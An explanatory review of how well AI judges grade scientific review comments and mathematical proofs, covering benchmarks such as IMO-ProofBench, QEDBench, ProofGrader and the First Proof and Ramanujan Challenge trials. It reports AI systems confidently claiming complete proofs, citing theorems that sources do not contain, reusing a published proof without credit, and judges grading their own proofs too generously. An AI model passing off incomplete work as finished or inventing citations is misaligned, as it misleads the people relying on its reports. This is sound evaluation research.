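A second expert independently rated the reviews of 27 papers, which contained 908 criticisms. The two experts agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, on significance 59.9% and on evidence 88.0%. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.28, 0.31 and 0.12, respectively. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, a correction that is less sensitive to lopsided labels, which gives 0.82, 0.44 and 0.86.

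The higher figures for correctness mostly reflect agreement on criticisms that both experts considered correct. Of the 165 criticisms that at least one expert marked as wrong, both experts marked only 36 as wrong. On average, when one expert called a criticism wrong, the other agreed about 36% of the time.

AI reviewers are still wrong more often if a criticism counts as wrong only when both experts rejected it. The agreement rates and kappas for each type of review imply that both experts rejected about 25 of the 340 AI criticisms (7%) and 11 of the 568 human ones (2%). This comparison includes all the human reviewers, not just the best.

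GPT-5.2's lead on the combined measure is harder to assess because it depends on the ratings of significance, on which the experts agreed least. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between reviewers rather than create one. But if the experts shared a preference for the kind of point AI reviewers make, or for how confidently they make it, GPT-5.2 could lead even if its criticisms were no more useful.

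Human reviewers also disagree about whether to accept a paper. In 2014, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two independent committees judge about a tenth of its submissions. Both committees rejected 101 of the 166 papers and both accepted 22, according to *Code Replicability in Computer Graphics* (2020), and they split on the other 43. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) explain in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that this agreement was better than random, but not by a very large margin.

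The conference repeated the experiment in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, 35% less than random decisions would have produced. The reduction in 2014 was 31%. This reduction equals Cohen's kappa, so kappa was about 0.35 in 2021 and 0.31 in 2014, close to the experts' 0.31 on the significance of a criticism.

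The splits probably fell mostly among papers near the acceptance line, since clearly weak papers are easier to agree on. If both committees in 2014 reliably rejected the weaker half of the submissions, then all 43 splits were among the other 83 papers, a disagreement rate of 52%, which is no better than tossing coins. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it. Matching human accept-or-reject decisions is therefore a poor test of an AI reviewer, which is one reason Kim and colleagues give for rating individual criticisms.

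### AI judges in place of the experts

The researchers also asked three newer models to rate the 908 criticisms as the experts had. The table shows how often each model agreed with the first expert.

| Judge | Correctness | Significance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert | 85.8% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 56.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.0% | 56.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% | 54.0% | 87.4% |

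These results look close to the level of agreement between the human experts, which is easy to reach on correctness. The experts accepted about 89% of the criticisms, so a judge that accepted all of them would agree with an expert about 89% of the time. Averaged over both experts, Claude agreed 87% of the time and the other two models 82%.

A better test is whether a judge rejects the criticisms that both experts rejected. There were 36 of these, and GPT-5.4 accepted 13. One, from a Gemini review, was that a paper was attempting something mathematically impossible because of a known problem with data on relative quantities. The problem is real, but the paper's method dealt with it, so both experts rejected the criticism. GPT-5.4 also rejected 41 criticisms that both experts had accepted, often because the paper partly addressed them.

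The AI judges agreed with each other on significance 85–89% of the time, compared with 60% for the two experts. The AI judges seem to share a standard, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't show whether it is better or worse than the experts'.

Despite these problems, the researchers used an AI judge to build PeerReview Bench, a benchmark that tests new AI reviewers on 78 of the papers. Precision is the share of a reviewer's criticisms that the AI judge rates as fully positive. Recall is the share of the fully positive human criticisms that the AI reviewer also makes. With a limit of five criticisms, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best balance of the two, with 75.5% precision and 38.4% recall. GPT-5.4 had 93.8% precision but only 26.6% recall. Raising its limit to 15 increased recall to 42.3%, with precision at 95.5%.

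The recall score does not count valid points that the human reviewers missed. The precision scores appear too high. The experts had rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as fully positive, but its precision on the benchmark is 88.9%. The corresponding figures are 53.1% and 75.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 50.2% and 53.4% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models wrote new reviews for the benchmark, which could explain some of the difference, but a gap of 29 points for GPT-5.2 and 3 for Gemini 3.0 Pro suggests that the AI judge is more lenient towards some reviewers than others.

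## Grading competition and university proofs

The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study often disagreed about whether a criticism mattered. Mathematical proofs leave less room for such disagreement, because a proof is valid only if every step follows from what came before. One false step can invalidate a long, otherwise correct argument. Experts may differ over how much detail a step needs or how much credit an incomplete proof deserves, but they should usually agree on whether a step is false.

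A correct final answer does not show that a proof is valid. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) describes a problem that asked for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's model o3 tried functions of the form g(x) = ax + b, found g(x) = 5x and gave it as the only solution. The answer is right, but o3 never ruled out functions of any other form. Such gaps are common. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov et al., 2025), o3's score fell by almost 30% when a valid proof was required as well as a correct final answer, and the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 8%.

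Computers can check proofs written in formal languages such as Lean, but mathematicians and AI systems write most proofs in ordinary language, so someone has to read them to check them.

### How an AI judge marks a proof

Luong and colleagues built IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Human experts mark each solution from 0 to 7, as at the Olympiad. The AI judge, ProofAutoGrader, is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that contains the problem, the solution to be marked, a correct reference solution and marking guidelines for that problem. It also contains instructions to verify every step and to be careful with solutions that "pretend" to be correct. The model must choose one of four marks: 7 for a complete and rigorous proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for substantial progress of a kind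 listed in the guidelines, and 0 for anything less.

More detailed marking schemes divide the points between the steps of a solution. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, give an example from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants had to prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a root that is not a real number. The scheme awards:

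- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case
- 2 points for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position
- 2 points for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row
- 2 points for proving that the roots of such a polynomial can't all be real and distinct

A solution that stops after the second step gets at most 3 points, and one with a flawed proof of the last step gets at most 5.

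AI judges rely heavily on reference solutions and marking schemes. o3's mark was within one point of the experts' mark 76.5% of the time when it had both, but 49.5% of the time when it had only the problem and the proof. Without the extra material, its marks were 0.9 points too high on average. It especially overrated bad proofs. For example, it called a proof of a 2022 problem from the Putnam, an American university competition, "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points. With the material, it identified an inequality in the proof that fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point.

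Some of this agreement comes from using the same marking scheme as the experts. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme, written by the same model from the same prompt, the share of marks within one point fell from 76.5% to 70.0%.

### A false step that the judge accepted

One IMO-ProofBench problem asks for a proof that

x² + y² + z² + t² ≥ xyzt

for all positive numbers that satisfy 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. Write P for the product xyzt. A model began with a standard result, the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, which for four numbers gives x + y + z + t ≥ 4∜P. It substituted this into the condition and concluded that 8∜P ≥ P.

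This does not follow. Under the condition, 2(x + y + z + t) is at least P, and by the standard result it is also at least 8∜P, but these two facts don't determine whether P or 8∜P is larger. For example, let x = 81 and y = z = t = 1. The product P is 81 and twice the sum is 168, so the condition holds, but 8∜81 is 24, which is less than 81.

The false conclusion is tempting because it implies that P is at most 16, which would nearly finish the problem. Applying the standard result to the squares gives x² + y² + z² + t² ≥ 4√P, and 4√P is at least P whenever P is at most 16. The false step therefore hides the need to deal with products above 16. For those, the sum of the squares is at least a quarter of the square of the sum, which the condition makes at least P²/16, and this is larger than P when P is above 16.

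The human expert gave the proof 0 out of 7. ProofAutoGrader accepted the false step, even though it had a correct solution for comparison and a warning about deceptive proofs. It wrote that the student had applied the standard result correctly and that substituting it into the condition "yields" 8∜P ≥ P. Luong and colleagues report that ProofAutoGrader often misses errors of this kind.

In another case, the judge was much harsher than the expert. A model solved a geometry problem in an unexpected way, using a lemma, or intermediate result, that was false as stated. It omitted the condition that a certain line segment has a fixed slope. With that condition, the lemma is easy to prove, and the rest of the solution was complete, so the expert gave the solution 6 points. ProofAutoGrader gave it 0 because the lemma was false and the argument "fundamentally flawed". Luong and colleagues also suggest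 that the judge may pick up nuances that human graders overlook, though they give no examples.

### Accurate averages and wrong marks

Luong and colleagues had ProofAutoGrader mark 840 solutions by 14 models and compared each model's average mark with its average from human experts. The correlation was 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). For 170 internal Google systems, it was 0.87 on the advanced problems.

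High correlations are easier to reach when the models' scores differ greatly. On the basic problems, the experts gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think 83.8% of the available points and Claude Opus 4 only 11.9%, so even a crude judge could rank them correctly. Averaging also removes much of the judge's error. If a judge is typically off by two points on a single proof, and its errors are independent and as often too high as too low, its average over 30 proofs will typically be off by only 2/√30, or about 0.37 points. A constant shift doesn't affect correlation either, so a judge whose average for every model was exactly one point too high would still have a correlation of 1 with the experts.

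The researchers also made a confusion matrix, a table that counts the solutions for each combination of expert category and judge category. The most common mix-up was between "incorrect" and "partial". These are one point apart on the judge's scale, so such mistakes barely change an average. Larger mistakes can cancel out. If a judge gives 7 points to a worthless proof and 0 to a perfect one, both scores are as wrong as possible, but their average is correct.

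IMO-GradingBench, also from Luong and colleagues, tests the grading of individual proofs. It contains 1,000 solutions, split roughly equally between four categories of expert mark, and the judge receives only the problem and the solution. The most accurate model, o3, chose the experts' category 54.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.3%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Both would probably have done better with reference solutions and guidelines, so averaging explains only part of the gap between these results and the high correlations.

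### Lenient judges of university proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI judges on proofs from advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems. Forty-eight people with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, with two experts per problem where possible and a third to settle disagreements. A proof passes if it scores at least 0.9, which allows for one small oversight. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

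The table shows three of the AI judges. The figures marked "about" follow from the other two in the same row.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Passed, of those the experts failed | Failed, of those the experts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3 had the pass rate closest to the experts', partly because its mistakes cancelled out. Out of every 1,000 proofs, it passed about 128 that the experts had failed and failed about 83 that they had passed. GPT-5.2 Pro passed the smallest share of the proofs that the experts had failed, but they had still failed about one in six of the proofs it passed. Its kappa with the experts works out to about 0.56.

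These figures make the judges look somewhat worse than they are. A proof with one small mistake that doesn't affect the rest scores 0.75 and fails. Passing such a proof is a less serious error than passing one whose argument doesn't work, but the table counts both the same way.

Leniency also depended on the field. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging objects, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs an average of 0.36 higher than the experts did, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in complex analysis accept familiar steps without a full derivation, while the AI judges penalise the omission. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, with correlations of about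 0.16, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

In one graph theory problem, models skipped an essential part of the proof. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by lines, called edges. If it can be drawn on a page without crossings, it has a dual, made by placing a new vertex in each region of the drawing and running a new edge across each old one. The problem depended on a one-to-one correspondence between a graph and its dual, which the models assumed instead of proving. They also ignored the requirement that the graph be connected, meaning all in one piece.

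If a graph is connected, each of its vertices sits in its own region of the dual. Two separate triangles have six vertices, but their dual has only five regions, so the correspondence fails. A proof that never mentions connectedness can still read well because it contains no visible error. Human experts often took off between half and three quarters of the marks when a proof skipped a central derivation or made an unjustified assumption, while AI judges often gave credit for persuasive structure.

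### What ProofGrader gets wrong

Ma and colleagues used their experiments to design an AI judge called ProofGrader. It runs o3 five times with a reference solution and marking scheme, then takes the median mark. They tested it on 435 solutions that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 145 competition problems. ProofGrader's mark was within one point of the expert mark on 77.7% of solutions. When two experts marked the same solution, they were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. ProofGrader was more than one point too generous on 10.8% of solutions and more than one point too harsh on 12.2%.

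To see what went wrong, the researchers read 50 solutions where at least two of the five runs had differed from the experts' mark by two points or more. ProofGrader sometimes gave credit to solutions that looked complete because they had the expected sections and lemmas, in an order that closely followed the marking scheme, even though the central claim was false. In one, o3 did several manipulations correctly but rewrote a key condition incorrectly, so that it seemed to hold for a range of values when it didn't.

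ProofGrader also treated fatal gaps as small ones. One DeepSeek-R1 proof depends entirely on the claim that a certain expression is never negative, which simple counterexamples disprove. ProofGrader tends to treat such an error as a missing justification and give partial credit. It had similar trouble with elaborate methods. For example, Gemini built an argument around "height functions" without checking that the paths it described never cross, which the method requires.

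Some of ProofGrader's harsh marks were for mistakes that did not affect the validity of the proof. DeepSeek-R1 began one solution with incorrect equations, then started again and found a valid proof. A human grader would mark only the final proof, but ProofGrader also deducted marks for the abandoned attempt. In another solution, o3 mislabelled a point in a valid geometric argument, and ProofGrader treated everything that depended on the point as unproven.

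ProofGrader made errors on 28.9% of o3's solutions, 23.3% of Gemini's and 16.9% of DeepSeek-R1's. One explanation is that ProofGrader runs on o3, and a model has trouble detecting its own mistakes. A single run of o3 with the same materials marked o3's own proofs 0.37 points too low on average, so favouritism does not seem to be the cause. Another explanation is that better proofs are harder to mark. o3 had the highest average score in five of the six competitions, and a judge can often quickly tell that a very weak proof deserves 0. When Ma and colleagues tested ProofGrader on two much weaker models, about 70% of whose solutions scored 0, its grades were within one point of the experts' 93.1% of the time.

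The evidence that judges have trouble grading their own proofs is stronger for other models. Given a reference solution and marking scheme, Gemini 2.5 Pro marked its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average. It marked DeepSeek-R1's proofs 0.45 points too high and showed almost no bias on o3's. Dekoninck and colleagues found that three of four models were least accurate when judging their own proofs. o3 gave the right verdict on 76.9% of its own proofs, a lower rate than for any other model's proofs in the comparison.

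### Choosing between proofs of the same problem

A judge that marks imperfectly can still be useful for picking the best of several attempts. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. The proofs picked by the judge ProofGrader averaged 4.14 points out of 7. The experts' picks averaged 4.62, and the picks of a judge that could only label proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48.

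The two groups disagree about whether comparing proofs directly helps. In experiments by Dekoninck and colleagues, the model o4-mini wrote eight proofs per problem and then judged them to pick one. Marking each proof separately raised the share of problems with a correct chosen proof from 26% to 36%, while a tournament of pairwise comparisons raised it to 47%. Ma and colleagues found instead that ProofGrader's separate marks beat tournaments. A likely reason is that ProofGrader had a marking scheme, a fixed standard that o4-mini lacked when it marked proofs separately. In both experiments the candidates could differ greatly in quality, so the results are only weak evidence about near-equal pairs.

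### How often the experts are wrong

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six models, mostly for school competition problems. Its 13 human graders had competed at the IMO or reached the final stages of selection for it. They labelled each proof correct or incorrect, following guidelines on which omissions were acceptable. About 10% of the proofs went to two graders, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If both graders are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, each is wrong about 5% of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² is about 0.904.

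The graders may miss a larger share of the flaws. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error. About 57% of the proofs in the corpus are incorrect. If every disagreement arose this way, each grader would have to miss the flaw in about 9% of the incorrect proofs to produce disagreement on 9.6% of all proofs. The figure would be higher if the graders tend to miss the same flaws.

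Several AI judges came close to this level of agreement on a test set of 292 proofs. GPT-5 matched the human labels 89.3% of the time, and 90.8% with a majority vote over five runs. Giving it a reference solution did not help, perhaps because judging whether a proof is valid depends less on having one than awarding partial credit does. GPT-4.1 matched the labels only 61.4% of the time, which is worse than rejecting every proof, since 64% of them were incorrect.

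Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that the best AI judges perform at a human level. If about 5% of the labels are wrong and GPT-5's mistakes are independent of the graders', its majority vote is right about 95% of the time, the same as a grader. But the test set is small, so GPT-5's 90.8% agreement with the labels could easily be off by three points. The labels were also not fully independent of AI, because after the first several hundred proofs the graders could see a list of possible problems compiled by o4-mini. The graders said the list helped them find errors, but their rate of agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts did not change significantly.

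GPT-5.2 Pro is newer than GPT-5, but its error rates on QEDBench imply that it agreed with the experts on only about 82% of proofs. University mathematics may be harder to judge, and many nearly complete proofs fall close to QEDBench's pass mark. Human graders can also disagree about such material. *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea et al., 2026) reports kappas between 0.48 and 0.83 for pairs of human graders on graduate-level graph theory proofs. The human graders and an AI judge disagreed most often when a proof was long-winded or almost complete.

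Experts also make mistakes when they write the problems. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult, expert-written mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. If the answer key is wrong, the program marks the correct answer wrong every time. Because this happens to every model, comparing their scores may not reveal the mistake.

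## Refereeing AI proofs of unpublished research problems

Graders of competition problems can follow a marking scheme, but a mathematician who referees new research usually has to decide without one whether an unfamiliar argument works. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, comes closer to this situation by testing AI systems on problems that arose in mathematicians' own work. The mathematicians had solved the problems but not published the solutions, so AI systems could not look them up.

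### Claimed proofs without formal grading

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten problems in February and kept their own proofs encrypted until 13 February. Anyone could try the problems, and there was no grading scheme. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten in the organisers' own trials, but only two held up under expert review.

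OpenAI posted its own attempts on 14 February. After feedback from experts, it said at least five were probably correct, and its chief scientist later raised the number to six. Mathematicians soon pointed out possible gaps in at least one of the six. Experts also disputed several solutions that people had posted on forums, according to Gazzetta's Greek news report *Πέρασε η AI το πιο δύσκολο τεστ μαθηματικών;*. The organisers did not grade any of these submissions, so there is no reliable count of how many were wrong.

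### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited referees (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). The ten problems came from different fields, and their contributors had proofs of at most eight pages, each checked by another expert. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had solved none of the problems in short trials.

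Four systems each had 24 hours and no human help. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received one prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times to draft and revise a proof. ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University) and Moonshot (UCLA) mainly used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, while Momus (Princeton) used Gemini 3.1 Pro. ProofCouncil produced nothing for one problem because of errors on OpenAI's servers, leaving 39 solutions.

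The organisers replaced the systems' names with random animal names and gave each solution to two or three of 30 specialists, who met at Harvard for two days. The referees chose between four verdicts:

- Essentially flawless: any objections are about style.
- Minor revisions: there are a few errors that are easy to correct.
- Major revisions: the strategy may work, but fixing the proof needs significant work.
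- Reject: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

When a proof had an error or gap, referees chose between minor and major revisions based on whether they would trust a specialist to fix it without anyone checking the correction. A correct, comprehensible proof could not be rated below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. The top two verdicts therefore count as passes. An editorial board used the referees' reports to reach one verdict per solution.

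| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Momus's score may understate its ability because its developers reported that timeouts had corrupted parts of the run.

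Some passing solutions had serious attribution problems. Several solutions to a geometry problem closely followed a published proof by the mathematician who had contributed the problem. ProofCouncil's solution even reused his labels without citing him. Abouzaid and colleagues say that such a submission from a person would have been flagged for plagiarism.

### Passing over the hardest step

The referees repeatedly complained that the AI systems worked through routine steps in meticulous detail and then skipped the hardest one. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 8, about combinatorial objects called matroids, was clear and covered easy material at length. The crucial step got only one vague paragraph, which relied on insufficient standard arguments and cited important but irrelevant works.

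Its solution to problem 4, in geometry, "quoted" a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, so the rest of the proof followed trivially. It attributed this theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, which contains no such statement. On problem 3, in probability, both ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Moonshot relied on two lemmas that do not seem to appear in the sources they cited, and the referees found a counterexample to one of Moonshot's.

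Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *RMA*, describe such proofs as failing by omission, because they read as finished but lack a required part. The AI reviewers in Litvak's test also could not find omissions. An invented citation should be easier to catch, but only if the reader opens the cited paper and knows the subject well enough to notice that its theorem is weaker than claimed.

### Four attempts at one problem

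Problem 5 shows how small the difference can look. It concerned a quantity that varies along a line segment and changes over time under diffusion, random noise and a push that acts only where the quantity is exactly zero. The task was to prove or disprove that this process has at most one equilibrium, meaning a probability distribution over its possible states that does not change over time. Standard methods fail because the push is too irregular, and the contributors needed four to five weeks to find their proof.

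ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof. It correctly showed that an equilibrium exists, which is the easier part. To show that the equilibrium is unique, it used a theorem about sets of states that have zero probability in the equilibrium. It claimed that, by this theorem, the process spends no time in such a set from any starting state, but the theorem guarantees this only for almost every starting state.

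A second equilibrium could consist entirely of exceptions, even though the exceptions have zero probability in the known equilibrium. For example, suppose that a particle jumps every second to a random point between 0 and 1, but stays put forever if it is at exactly 0.5. The uniform distribution is an equilibrium, because the particle has zero probability of landing on exactly 0.5. From every starting point except 0.5, the particle behaves as the theorem requires once it has jumped. But a particle that starts at 0.5 never leaves, so always being at 0.5 is a second equilibrium.

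ChatGPT 5.5 Pro misquoted a property that it had called the "key point", so the wrong citation hid the central difficulty. All three referees recommended rejection, and the editors noted that a non-expert would find the error hard to pinpoint.

ProofCouncil solved the same problem. It proved an estimate that controls the push, then used it to show that if a set has zero probability in the equilibrium of a simpler process without the push, the original process has zero probability of being in that set after a finite time. Uniqueness then follows by a classical argument. All three referees called the solution essentially flawless, and part of it was stronger than the human proof.

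Of the other two systems' responses, Moonshot's listed conditions that would imply uniqueness but stated that none had been shown to hold, and Momus's was presented as a partial solution. A non-specialist could therefore have set these two responses aside, but would have had trouble telling ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof from ProofCouncil's.

### How often the referees disagreed

For 24 of the 39 solutions, the editors' summaries show whether the referees recommended the same verdict, and in 22 they did. The other two were both ProofCouncil's. On its solution to problem 1, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and the other "minor revisions". On its solution to problem 8, the referees debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. The referees agreed in all 24 cases about whether the solution should pass.

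The referees agreed with each other far more than conference committees or scientists rating review comments did, as one would expect for proofs. But they met in person and could ask each other mathematical questions, so their verdicts were not fully independent, even though the organisers had told them to make their own judgments.

Another group's selection of solutions gives a clue about the remaining cases. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used the referee reports to build FirstProofGradingBench, a test for AI judges. They dropped all of one system's solutions for having so many errors. They do not name the system, but it was almost certainly Momus, and removing its solutions leaves 29. They then kept only the solutions in which all referees had found major faults or all had found essentially none. This left 16 proofs,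 13 flawed and 3 correct.

Without Momus, the editors had failed 13 solutions and passed 16. So the benchmark appears to include every failing solution, and the 13 solutions it left out had all passed. At least six of those were left out because their referees had unanimously asked for minor revisions, a verdict that Barkallah and colleagues' rule excludes. Disagreement among referees could therefore explain the loss of at most seven solutions, about a quarter of all 29. Since the editors passed all seven, the referees probably disagreed about whether an essentially correct proof needed corrections.

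The benchmark therefore leaves out proofs that fall between flawless and seriously flawed, so an AI judge's score would drop little if it mistook a clumsy explanation or a missing citation for a fatal error. Verdicts alone would be a poor measure, because a judge that rejected all 16 proofs would be right 81% of the time. Barkallah and colleagues instead ask whether a judge can find the errors that the referees reported.

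### Checking a proof one piece at a time

The 13 flawed proofs contain 24 errors in total. To get credit for finding one, an AI judge has to quote the faulty passage and describe what is wrong with it. Barkallah and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in two ways. The baseline reads the whole proof and lists its errors. Their own method works in three steps:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a series of modules, such as lemmas, each with its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language.
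2. The model checks each module separately, assuming that any other modules it relies on are correct.
3. The model combines the reports, filters out minor objections and locates the remaining errors in the original proof.

The rewriting can expose a faulty step that looks correct in a long proof. In a competition proof from another test, one lemma showed that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative −d. The proof later used this lemma as if it showed that all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the lemma but not this stronger claim. The model identified the difference when it was given only the lemma and the later argument.

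On FirstProofGradingBench, one run of this method had a detection rate of 66% and a precision of 77%, compared with 54% and 76% for the baseline. Barkallah and colleagues then pooled the errors reported in several runs, which tends to raise the detection rate and lower precision. Pooling raised their method's detection rate to 71% but barely changed the baseline's, so repeating the baseline mostly added false alarms.

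With only 24 errors, these differences are small. The two methods found about 16 and 13 errors in one run, and extra runs added about one to the higher total. If the errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 24 would be about 47% to 82%. Several errors come from the same proof, so the result is even less certain.

Some of the errors are not subtle. At least two of the 13 flawed proofs include an explicit statement that they are incomplete, and at least two others do not address the problem as posed. Barkallah and colleagues gave both methods a separate step to check that the proof addresses the right problem.

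Precision was calculated as if the referees had reported every error. If they missed any, some of the "false" alarms may be real errors. GPT-5.5 also merged the referees' reports into the list of errors and decided which of the judges' reports matched errors on that list. The three remaining systems mainly used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so the judge was checking proofs by a closely related model. The benchmark can't show how well the judge would do on proofs from other models.

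Barkallah and colleagues also tested a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later announced corrections. These errors occurred naturally, unlike the planted ones in the peer-review experiments. Both methods missed roughly 40% of these errors even after eight runs. The same model found around 90% of the faulty steps in competition proofs, so good results on such proofs are a poor guide to how well it checks research mathematics.

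### An AI critic that missed the gap

In *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026), one instance of GPT-5.5 Pro writes the proof and another acts as a judge, criticising each draft. If this critic accepts a draft, a fresh critic that has not seen the earlier discussion must accept it too. On problem 10, the original critic accepted drafts at seven points, but the fresh critic rejected all of them. The referees later asked for major revisions.

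On problem 3, however, the critic rejected every draft, while the referees passed the final version with minor revisions. On problem 8 the critic made the opposite mistake and accepted a proof that failed. The proof depended on a claim presented as known, but one of the two citations for it covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time on how to prove it, but they agreed that a proof would take substantial work.

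Schmitt and colleagues later gave GPT-5.5 Pro this solution again. It partly identified the weak point but underestimated how much of the proof was missing, and recommended only minor revisions. When it also saw the human solution, it recommended major revisions instead. After reading the referee reports, it agreed that the central claim had no proof and no support in the cited papers.

### Negative scores for wrong proofs

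In June, a system lost nothing by submitting a bad proof. The third batch, in October 2026, introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer when they lacked a correct one. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that roughly 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. If a wrong proof loses as many points as a correct one earns, a system should submit a proof only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

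ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. A harness called MerLean solved four. Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems, scoring zero on each, and solved three of the other five. Its success rate on the problems it answered (60%) was still lower than GPT-6 Astra's on all ten (70%), but the sample is too small to show much about how well either system judges its own proofs.

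The fifth system, Humanize, used the open-weight model Kimi K3. *Frontier AI Systems Solve up to 9/10 Problems in First Proof Benchmark* (First Proof, 2026) reports that Humanize solved none of the problems and that every proof it submitted contained major errors. Citations had improved since June, but the referees still judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

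### AI grading in the Ramanujan Challenge

First Proof needed about 30 specialists to referee a few dozen solutions. The Ramanujan Challenge, a set of number theory problems open to the public in July and August 2026, received 228 submissions with 4,802 pages of proofs. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI grading on 137 of the submissions. The human graders judged 54 of the written proofs correct and 30 partial, and found major issues in the other 53.

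Three AI judges (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna) gave the same verdict as the human graders on 66.2% of the proofs, with a kappa of 0.50. The judges had more trouble with less serious faults. They passed about 4% of the proofs with major issues but about 26% of the partial proofs, which could have a gap that did not undermine the whole argument.

Sorani and colleagues then tried a more elaborate procedure. Each model summarised the written proof and any accompanying code separately, listed problems in each and compared the two summaries, then used this material to reach its verdicts. Agreement with the human graders rose from 54.2% to 63.3% for the code, but fell to 63.3% for the written proofs, with a kappa of 0.46.

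The procedure mainly made the judges stricter about written proofs. Across the three models, the number of times they passed a proof that the human graders had not passed fell from 29 to 20, while the number of times they failed to pass a correct proof rose from 46 to 58. The judges did not become more accurate overall, but the change could be worthwhile if accepting a bad proof is much worse than sending a good one back for another look.

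Only one person graded each part of a submission, so the human verdicts don't show how often two experts would have agreed. The graders also read AI summaries and used OpenAI's Codex to help check the proofs, so their verdicts were not fully independent of AI.

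## Errors in medicine and law

Medical and legal texts are less self-contained than mathematical proofs, which a mathematician can usually check from the page alone. A clinical note summarises a patient whom the reader may never have met, and a decision that looks wrong may have had a good reason that nobody wrote down. A legal judgment depends on statutes and earlier rulings that the reader has to know or look up. Specialists may do better than AI judges in these fields because they know more, or because they are better at filling in what the text leaves out. Some of their lead may also be due to researchers having tested older models.

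### One wrong sentence in a clinical note

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,848 clinical texts, each of which is either correct or contains one planted error. The error can be in the diagnosis, the next step in managing the patient, the choice of drug, the treatment, or the organism identified as the cause of an infection.

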